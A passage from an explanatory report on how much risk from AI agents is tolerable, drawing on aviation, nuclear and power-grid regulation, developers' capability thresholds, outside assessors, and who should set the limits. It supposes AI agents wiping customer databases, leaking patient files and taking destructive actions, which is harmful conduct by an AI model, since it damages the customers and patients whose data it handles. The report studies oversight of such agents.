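The aviation figure came from dividing up a larger limit, much as the developer did above. European guidance on the equivalent requirement, AMC 25.1309, explains the arithmetic. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one such accident per ten million flight-hours from all system failures together. They assumed, arbitrarily according to the guidance, that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of one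 in a billion per flight-hour.

The aircraft limit of one in a billion is per hour, while the nuclear industry's limit of 1 in 10,000 is per year, which accounts for most of the 100,000-fold difference between them. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible failures, each exactly at its limit, has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of a catastrophic failure each year. The two limits still aren't directly comparable, because one applies to aircraft failures and the other to deaths among people near a plant.

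Between the two nuclear levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 0.5% to 0.1%, saving $200,000 a year on average. If it costs $300,000 a year, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to add it under ALARP. At $5 million a year, the operator could refuse. Critics call the rule vague because it sets no threshold for "grossly disproportionate", and some blame it for excessive caution.

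US space regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, mainly to simplify licensing. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed the old rule and passes the new one. A developer that merges its limits can use more of the allowance where safeguards are expensive, but it has to estimate every hazard in the same unit to add them up.

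### Three ways to justify a level

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually justify a tolerable probability by looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. Each method works for some of an agent's actions.

To choose a tolerable probability, some regulators have looked at the risks people take in ordinary activities such as driving. For an agent, the closest equivalent is the error rate of the people who used to do the work. If clerks delete the wrong record once in 20,000 deletions and customers tolerate it, a developer could propose the same rate for its agent. This is reasonable if the agent does the same amount of work as the clerks did. But if deletions become so cheap that customers order 50 times as many, the same rate produces 50 times as many losses. Copies of an agent can also all fail at once, whereas clerks tend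 to make mistakes on different days.

The people an agent harms may also not have consented to the risk. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, but a patient whose medical file leaks may not have known that the hospital used an agent. Accepted risks such as driving are therefore a better guide when the customer who benefits from the agent also bears the loss.

The most common method seems to be copying a number someone else already uses. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, possibly because they copied one another. Engineers adopted the power grid's standard of one day of supply shortage in ten years in much the same way.

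There is much less agreement about large accidents. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, so a developer can probably find a precedent for the number they want. For example, a probability of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under a UK standard for transporting dangerous substances, but it is 100 times the level that a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels treats as unacceptable.

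Copying a number from another field also means converting its unit, and a developer could claim to follow aviation's limit of "one in a billion per flight-hour" under very different conversions. If the developer changes it to "one in a billion per action", an agent that takes ten million actions a day would have between three and four violations a year. If the developer instead applies the limit to each hour of an agent's work, and the agent takes 600 actions an hour, the tolerance is 1 in 600 billion per action.

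Copying how a limit changes with the size of the harm may be more useful. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the yearly probability limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability 100-fold, whereas a CVaR limit on a rare loss would cut it only tenfold. A developer who is especially worried about copies failing together could adopt a similar rule for the number of deleted records.

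Cost-benefit analysis suits errors that are frequent and measurable. Suppose an agent gets 1 in 10,000 refunds wrong, and each mistake costs $40 to correct. An extra check that halves the error rate would save 0.2 cents per refund, so the developer should add it if it costs less than that. The tolerable error rate is the one that remains when no further check would save more than it costs.

The method is much weaker for rare disasters, such as a wrong relay setting, because nobody can estimate their probability. The benefits are hard to measure too. Shipping regulators used data from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to calculate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as advances in basic science.

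In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. One alternative they describe is robust decision making, which climate planners use to test each option against many plausible futures. For example, a developer could look for a probability of wiping a database that would be acceptable whether the loss costs $1 million or $100 million. Few people have tried this method for advanced AI, so it is unclear how well it would work.

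### What AI developers do now

According to an April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues, leading AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds serve as a stand-in for risk because developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate how often someone will come to harm.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", but the policy doesn't define "significantly" as a number.

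The numbers in the policy describe AI capabilities. One threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, but readers could not infer from this how likely a catastrophe had become.

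OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also uses capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. For High capability, safeguards against misuse should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

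A capability threshold can still lead a developer to act quickly, without first needing to estimate the probability of a disaster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that level. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

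OpenAI plans to revise its framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about risk, as a goal. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Google DeepMind has used "alert thresholds". When a model reaches one, the company's governance bodies review a response plan, according to passages quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

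One weakness of capability thresholds for agents is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that can write a command to open a circuit breaker poses little direct risk to the grid until someone gives it a login. Koessler and colleagues also criticise developers for asking mainly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely that harm is. A threshold set this way can be too loose, but it can also be too strict, since other defences may prevent the harm.

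Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires to allow for errors in the assessment. Anthropic had a fixed sixfold buffer in an early version of its policy but dropped it in 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise one. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers also tend to judge each risk separately and rarely explain how they would add the risks up.

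### How moving baselines let total risk rise

Developers often look at marginal risk, which is how much a new system changes the risk compared with some baseline. This is sensible when people could get the same help elsewhere. For example, preventing a chatbot from giving instructions that are already available in libraries prevents little harm.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning about this "boiling frog" effect. If each new model may add up to 10% to the risk from the one before, every release could meet that limit while the risk grew to 2.6 times its original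 level after ten releases and 6.7 times after 20.

Comparisons with competitors make this worse, because two developers can each justify a risky release by pointing to the other. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. They also recommend stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

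Anthropic has a serious argument for considering what competitors do. It says that if a careful developer stops alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, for this reason, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The current policy still requires Anthropic to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and acknowledge when it is significant. It also requires higher-level approval when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision.

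These rules make a rising total harder to hide, but they don't cap it. The argument about competitors is much weaker for ordinary accidents, because a developer can prevent its own agent from wiping databases by adding a checker, whatever its rivals do. For such accidents, the developer should use an absolute limit, or at least a baseline with a fixed date.

### The case against numerical limits

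The main objection to setting a tolerable probability is that nobody can reliably estimate the risks from advanced AI. There are few past incidents, and the worst harms are rare and unlike anything that has happened before. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, a precise limit won't improve the decision much.

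This is a good reason not to let a limit decide everything, but the limit can still help a developer set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest doing this by modelling the steps from a capability to a harm. Suppose 20 groups a year try to break into power companies, and each has a 1% chance of success. The developer decides that its model may add at most 0.02 successful attacks a year. If all 20 groups can use the model, the limit allows it to raise each group's chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. If safeguards keep 18 of them out, the limit allows it to raise the chance for each of the other two from 1% to 2%. The developer then looks for the test score at which the model would give that much help. The estimates may be poor, but other people can see and dispute them.

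A limit also gives developers a reason to report low estimates. With enough uncertain inputs, a company can usually find a plausible calculation that stays under its limit. Koessler and colleagues reply that a limit chosen in advance at least prevents the company from deciding afterwards that a high estimate is acceptable. They also suggest using outside assessors, or giving each assessor only one step of the calculation. For a biological attack, different people could estimate the chances of planning it, obtaining the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it, so that nobody could easily adjust their answer to reach a desired total. But if shared optimism leads all five assessors to estimate half the true probability, the combined estimate will be one thirty-second of the true figure.

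False precision is a related danger. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. An estimate of 0.8% doesn't show that a risk is below a 1% limit if the plausible range runs from 0.01% to 20%. The developer should therefore report the range and compare its upper end with the limit. For many rare disasters, the upper end would exceed the limit, and the developer would need a barrier instead.

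Some people also object that a general-purpose model has too many uses for any developer to foresee. Koessler and colleagues accept this but reply that a limit can specify which harms count. For example, it could cover only harm that comes directly from using the model and leave out lost jobs. Setting any limit also involves hard moral choices, such as how to value a life or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. A developer who releases an agent without a limit still makes those choices but doesn't write them down.

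Numerical limits have practical advantages too. If a developer measures two risks in the same unit, it can see when it is spending $1 million to prevent one harm while $50,000 would prevent an equal harm elsewhere. A limit also leaves engineers free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that requires a particular safeguard may soon be out of date.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. A company that exceeds a threshold could have to notify its board, run deeper tests or bring in outside evaluators, much as a failed grid assessment in Texas triggers a review.

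A developer can easily ignore a limit that only informs its decisions when a release is worth billions of dollars. There is less need for such an advisory limit on an agent's common errors, such as wrong refunds and misfiled tickets, because the developer can count them. It could make the limit binding for these errors and stop the agent from issuing refunds when the error rate is too high. For catastrophes, where the estimates are mostly judgement, Koessler and colleagues' advice to use the limit only to inform decisions is more convincing.

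### A procedure for setting and revising the number

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. List the harms that matter and define each violation. Decide whose losses count and for how long afterwards. A flaw that an agent adds to software in December may not cause damage until March, so it is safer to count the violation when the agent makes the mistake.
2. Set a yearly limit for each harm before looking at test results. Use cost-benefit analysis for frequent errors with a known cost. For severe harms, set one level that is never acceptable and a much lower one that needs no further work, and apply ALARP between them.
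3. Add up the limits for severe harms and check that the total is still acceptable.
4. Forecast how many actions could cause each harm in the coming year. Use a high forecast, because the tolerance will be too loose if the agent is busier than expected.
5. Divide each yearly limit by that number to get a tolerance per action.
6. Work out how much testing the tolerance needs. If it would take longer than the developer can wait, add a barrier or don't let the agent take the action.
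7. Compare the upper end of the estimated risk with the limit, and decide in advance what will happen if it is too high.

Whoever approves the yearly limits should see the reasoning as well as the numbers.

The developer needs to revise the tolerance per action more often than the yearly limit. If the number of deletions doubles, the developer should halve the tolerance without waiting for an annual review. A new model, new tools or rewritten instructions may leave the tolerance unchanged, but the developer has to test again whether the agent meets it. The yearly limit should change only when there is new information about the harm or about what people will accept, not because the agent failed a test.

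How a developer should respond to a violation in use depends on the limit. Suppose the developer allows an average of 1,000 wrong refunds a year. If the errors are independent, 1,050 in one year could easily be due to chance, while 1,150 would be strong evidence that the agent's average exceeds the limit. For wiped databases, the limit was a 0.2% chance per year. If the agent wipes a database in the first year, either the developer was extremely unlucky or its estimate was wrong. The developer should assume the estimate was wrong and stop the agent from deleting anything until it finds out why.

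## Who should decide how much risk is tolerable?

A developer can divide a yearly limit into a tolerance for each action, but someone has to choose the yearly limit first. If an agent sends medical files to a stranger, the patients suffer most, and they probably had no say in the limit. Electricity regulation in North America splits such decisions among several bodies and lets outsiders object, whereas developers of AI agents mostly choose their own limits.

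### How authority over the grid is divided

In the United States, a single set of national rules, including N-1, covers sudden failures, while states and regional bodies largely decide how much generating capacity is enough.

The national rules rest on a 2005 law, now in *Title 16* of the U.S. Code. NERC drafts reliability standards for the main power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves each one or sends it back. FERC can't write its own version, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject. Approved standards bind every company that owns, runs or uses the main grid, and NERC can fine those that break them. Because NERC isn't a government agency, the law requires it to be independent of the companies it regulates, take public comments on its drafts and balance the interests involved.

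The same law doesn't allow NERC or FERC to order new power stations or enforce a standard for adequate supply, and it leaves the states' authority over adequacy in place. EPRI's *Practices and Standards* lists who calculated supply adequacy in each region in 2021–2022. PJM's board did so in the mid-Atlantic, a state commission in Florida, and the utilities in much of the Southeast. Nearly all used a limit of 0.1 days a year.

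Before a draft standard reaches FERC, the industry votes on it. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) explains that voters belong to ten segments, such as generators, transmission owners, and large and small electricity customers. A draft passes if at least 75% of those who signed up for the ballot respond and two-thirds of the weighted segment vote is in favour. A segment with ten or more voters has one vote, which its members share. In a smaller segment, each voter has a tenth of a vote. If four customer representatives oppose a draft and 40 generators support it, the customers have 0.4 of a vote and the generators have one. A "no" vote without a written comment doesn't count.

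In spring 2026, a revision of the planning standard TPL-001 passed with 82.6%, according to NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary RRS 310* (2026). In 2024, however, the balloting process twice failed to produce standards that FERC had ordered, one on cold weather and one on how solar, wind and similar plants cope with disturbances. NERC's board had to finish them using a special power it had held for over a decade but never used. NERC's paper also reports that the two customer segments are "chronically undersubscribed". In a survey for the paper, some participants complained that large utilities dominate by voting in several segments.

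FERC can also make a voluntary commitment mandatory. NERC had already planned to file standards for data centres and other large computing loads by the end of 2026. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued on July 16, made that date binding because the commission wanted more certainty than a voluntary timeline could give. Six days later, 3,000 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid in Northern Virginia.

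### How Texas chose its numbers

After the deadly winter storm of February 2021, the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 3, the law behind the state's new standard for supply shortages (The Daily Texan, *Public Utility Commission adopts reliability standards for ERCOT power grid*, 2024). The legislature left the state's utility commission to set the numbers.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication of New 16 TAC §25.508* (2024) came out on June 13. Anyone could comment until July 15, but the commission would hold a hearing only if someone requested it. Under the draft, shortages too large for operators to manage by rotating outages among customers could occur in at most 0.25% of simulated years, or about once in 400 years.

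Most of the argument was about that 0.25% limit. Arnett, in *Public Utility Commission Establishes the ERCOT Reliability Standard*, gives a lawyer's account that favours the cities. Two groups representing cities argued that to meet the limit, Texas would have to hold shortages of any size to one in 27 years, instead of the one in ten years stated in the draft. They asked for 1%. Generating companies wanted stricter tolerances, and one, NRG Energy, argued that the commission must change the market whenever the grid failed the test.

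The commission sided with the cities on both points and loosened Texas's limit on the largest shortages by a factor of four in under three months. Its staff wrote that 1% better balanced reliability against "expensive outcomes driven solely by modeling assumptions". The commissioners approved the rule on August 29, according to the American Public Power Association, and the written order followed in September.

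The commission had a good claim to make this decision. Elected legislators had told it to act. It published a draft and heard from opposing sides before deciding, and its staff gave reasons. If Texans dislike the result, they can press their legislators to change the law.

The process was much worse at finding out what ordinary customers wanted. A resident who objected to the 0.25% had a month to comment and first had to understand the term "exceedance tolerance." The most vocal participants had money at stake, because when Texas needs more capacity, generators earn more and cities pay higher bills. According to the proposal, the rule would probably impose no cost on those who had to comply with it. That estimate didn't cover customers, who could still pay for any market changes that followed a failed assessment.

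### Who decides for AI?

In the European Union, the main guidance for developers of the most advanced models is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the nine-month drafting of the code's safety chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the EU's AI Act.

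The code lets the developer choose which levels of risk are acceptable, but requires it to write them down and justify them. Before releasing a model, the developer must compare the model's risks with those levels and add safeguards if the risks are too high. It must also give the EU's AI Office its full framework and describe any process by which governments or other outsiders influence a release. The Georgetown University research group CSET (2025) points out that people may tolerate different amounts of risk, and that commercial interests could easily make developers less cautious.

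The numbers in the code are mostly deadlines. CSET describes a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations used in training, above which EU law presumes that a model could pose a systemic risk. This threshold determines which developers have extra duties, not how much risk they may impose. The safety chapter applies to the developers of models, not to AI systems built on them. If a hospital connects an agent to its patient records, the chapter says that the model's developer should consider such uses as far as it can foresee them, but it gives the hospital no duties.

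California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident.

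An executive order in June 2026 created a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI had limited a release at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so if officials apply a numerical limit on risk, the public can't see it.

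The EU code and California's law both require developers to state their own criteria, but neither sets a tolerable probability of harm. The criteria can be levels of AI ability instead of probabilities, so a developer could comply with both without deciding how often it is acceptable for its agent to wipe a database.

### What outside assessors may examine and publish

Developers have started to let outsiders check some of their judgements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

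OpenAI described agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even redactions that are narrow in principle can remove a lot. In November, METR published its conclusion about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, but readers had to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR was still able to say publicly that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration.

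These assessors resemble NERC's auditors more than the Texas commission. They can report that a developer has misjudged a risk or broken its own policy, but have no authority to decide how much risk is acceptable or to stop a release. Their access comes from an agreement with the developer, so it is less secure than a right written into law.

### What the experts preferred

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society who should set such limits. The 166 participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

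| Who should set the thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments only | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies only | −1.43 |

"Companies only" had the lowest score of all 98 statements. The second lowest, "companies for now", is fairly close to how things work today. Having both companies and governments decide scored only about zero, so the participants seem to have wanted other people involved too.

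Participants gave the highest score, 1.56, to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold. They gave the second highest, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They also thought that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They preferred accredited outside bodies to check compliance (1.28), but did not seriously object to companies doing so (0.79).

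Participants were less sure that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative. Agreement averaged 0.62, and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed. On whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, the average was exactly zero. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates.

People who worked for private companies differed from the rest on some points. They gave a score of 0.5 to the idea that companies should notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33.

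The survey is a reasonable guide to what specialists thought in autumn 2024, before the EU code existed, though fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and two-thirds of those who gave their location came from the United States, Britain, France or Canada. The panel option is also easy to like because it includes nearly everyone, but it doesn't specify who would choose the members or what would happen if the companies on a panel wanted a limit ten times looser than the patients did. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

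### What Australians said, and the "4,000 times" claim

In a survey of 933 members of the Australian public, 94% said they expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (Noetel, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 2026). The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026), so people answered before the agent incidents of 2026.

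A demand that AI be as safe as flying can't serve as a limit for an agent unless it specifies a unit for measuring risk.

Another question is more informative because it included a trade-off. Four in five respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and added 20 years to people's lives. These answers suggest that many Australians are more cautious than developers, although people may answer differently once they have a particular product to lose.

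Noetel's headline claim, that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above that of aviation, is weaker. The aviation figure is a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. The AI figure is a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, but this compares the risk over about 75 years with the risk of a single flight.

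The article doesn't show where the 4,000 comes from. Noetel probably compared deaths per year, because he likens the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which would mean about 330 people on each plane. The periods then match, but the result depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill, and the article doesn't give that number. With a 2% chance by 2100, the ratio could be almost anything:

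| Deaths if a catastrophe happens | Expected deaths a year | Compared with aviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,700 | 18 times |
| 800 million | 213,000 | 1,400 times |
| 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 times |
| 8 billion | 2.1 million | 14,000 times |

The figure of 4,000 is correct only if a catastrophe would kill more than a quarter of humanity. Some forecasters do worry about outcomes that bad, but "at least" is not justified without stating that assumption. The comparison is also between recorded deaths and forecasts of something that has never happened. Noetel describes the level of risk as one Australians "currently face", but the forecasts cover the rest of the century, and most of the risk could be decades away.

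The survey's less dramatic results are more relevant to who should decide. Only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When they had to choose between two worries, 74% chose too little government regulation of AI and 26% chose too much.

### Who has the best claim to choose?

Developers know their agents best and can tighten a limit on the day a problem appears. For many ordinary errors, they can reasonably settle the limit with their customers. If a shop's agent sometimes refunds too much and the shop bears the loss, the shop can compare error rates and buy a different agent. Developers have a much weaker claim to set the limit when the loss falls on someone outside the contract, such as a patient. They earn money from a release without paying for all the harm, so they have a reason to accept too much risk or to underestimate it.

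Fixing the limit before testing reduces this conflict, and CSET considers it a critical feature of the EU code. But the code lets developers update their frameworks as long as they record what changed and why. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment on absolute risk because competitors might not follow, which shows that a developer can abandon a voluntary limit when keeping it could put the developer at a competitive disadvantage. A developer's own limit is therefore better than none, but it gives patients little protection if they cannot enforce it.

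Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. Regulators act under laws that elected representatives passed, and they have no product to sell. They can also hold all competitors to the same limit, so a careful developer doesn't lose business to a reckless one. The main objection is that officials know too little about AI, and move too slowly, to choose sensible numbers.

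FERC's order on data centres partly answers this question. The commissioners could leave the design of the standard to others. They identified a problem, set a deadline of five and a half months, and kept the power to reject a poor draft. A regulator could similarly set a yearly limit for the most serious harms and let developers work out the tolerance for each action. It would still need a way to check the results, which is harder for agents than for the grid. Outside assessors with a legal right of access would help.

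Government involvement alone doesn't make a decision legitimate. A Texan could read the proposed limit, object to it and find out why the commission chose a different one. Nobody outside the US government can do that with its framework for AI models. There may be good security reasons to keep test results secret, but those reasons don't obviously apply to the level of risk officials are willing to accept.

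Expert standards bodies are good at settling technical questions. Engineers from rival companies can agree on what counts as a deletion, how to tally near misses, or how many test runs are needed to support a claim, and they can spot one another's tricks. But whether a 0.2% yearly chance of wiping a customer's database is acceptable depends on what people value, and engineers have no special authority on that. An industry body may also represent mainly those with the resources to take part, as NERC's undersubscribed customer segments suggest.

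Supporters of such bodies can point out that FERC makes the final decision on NERC's standards, and that a body can reserve seats for under-represented groups, though this is a modest remedy. One option in NERC's 2025 paper was a permanent voting body with two representatives from each of 11 sectors. Large and small customers together would have had two of the 22 seats, a smaller share than their current two of ten segments, although too few customers join those segments. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in February 2026 NERC's board accepted a plan to streamline voting. An AI standards body with the same structure would need to give hospitals, patients and small businesses enough votes to block a limit that suited only developers.

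A citizens' assembly would come closer to asking the people who bear the risk. Organisers choose residents by lot, as for a jury, and the members hear evidence and question experts before making a recommendation. The members aren't selling a product or running for office, and they have more time to reconsider their views than people answering a survey.

The usual objection to public input is that the public lacks the technical knowledge, and some of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues made it. Participants gave public input 0.66, the lowest score of any group they considered, while academic input scored 1.43. The public's lack of technical knowledge is a strong reason not to ask an assembly for a tolerance per action, such as 1 in 36.5 billion outgoing messages. But members could sensibly discuss whether to accept a 0.5% chance a year that a hospital agent leaks patients' files,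 if halving that chance would add $2 to each patient's bill. Experts could then convert their answer into a tolerance per action.

Whoever writes an assembly's question and picks its experts can steer the result, and voters can't remove members who choose badly. An assembly is probably best at advising a regulator, who would have to explain publicly any departure from its advice. Koessler and colleagues cite a precedent for public involvement, the US nuclear regulator's 1983 consultation on its risk thresholds.

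### People harmed in countries that had no say

All four arrangements usually apply only within one jurisdiction, but agents are used across borders. The Australians in Noetel's survey can't vote in California or the European Union, and a developer in San Francisco doesn't need their approval to release a model that Australian hospitals will use.

The grid has a smaller version of the problem. In the Iberian blackout, the plants that disconnected first were in Spain, but Portugal lost power too. US law addresses one case by letting New York set stricter reliability rules for itself, provided they don't reduce reliability outside the state. The law also requires NERC to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico, and NERC's proposed voting body would have had a separate Canadian sector.

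Countries can reasonably choose different levels of risk when their own residents bear the harm. EPRI lists limits of three hours of electricity shortage a year in France and Great Britain, eight in Ireland and 24 in Oman. If Oman accepts more shortages in exchange for cheaper power, Omanis experience both. An AI agent, however, may bring jobs and tax revenue to one country while leaking files that belong to people in another.

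The EU's rules could improve safety elsewhere without any agreement, because CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for each jurisdiction when training costs so much. But people outside the EU would depend on rules they had no part in writing and on levels of risk the developers chose. They may not be able to see those levels, since the code requires developers to publish summaries only in limited circumstances.

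An international limit would be more direct, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured harmonised thresholds (1.14). Governments would probably take years to agree on one, and might settle for a weak limit so that every country would accept it. New York's arrangement suggests that they could address the risk of a weak limit by treating it as a minimum and letting any country set a stricter one for agents used on its territory.

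The minimum would have to cover both the total risk and each country's share. Suppose a developer operates in 50 countries, and each allows it a 1% chance a year of a severe violation there. If the violations are independent, the developer could meet every country's limit and still have about a 39% chance a year of a severe violation somewhere. A worldwide limit of 1% would prevent that, but the developer could meet it while nearly all the risk fell on one country, perhaps one with old software and few people to check the agent's work. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. A worldwide limit for agents could include a similar rule for countries that are less able to detect or repair the damage.
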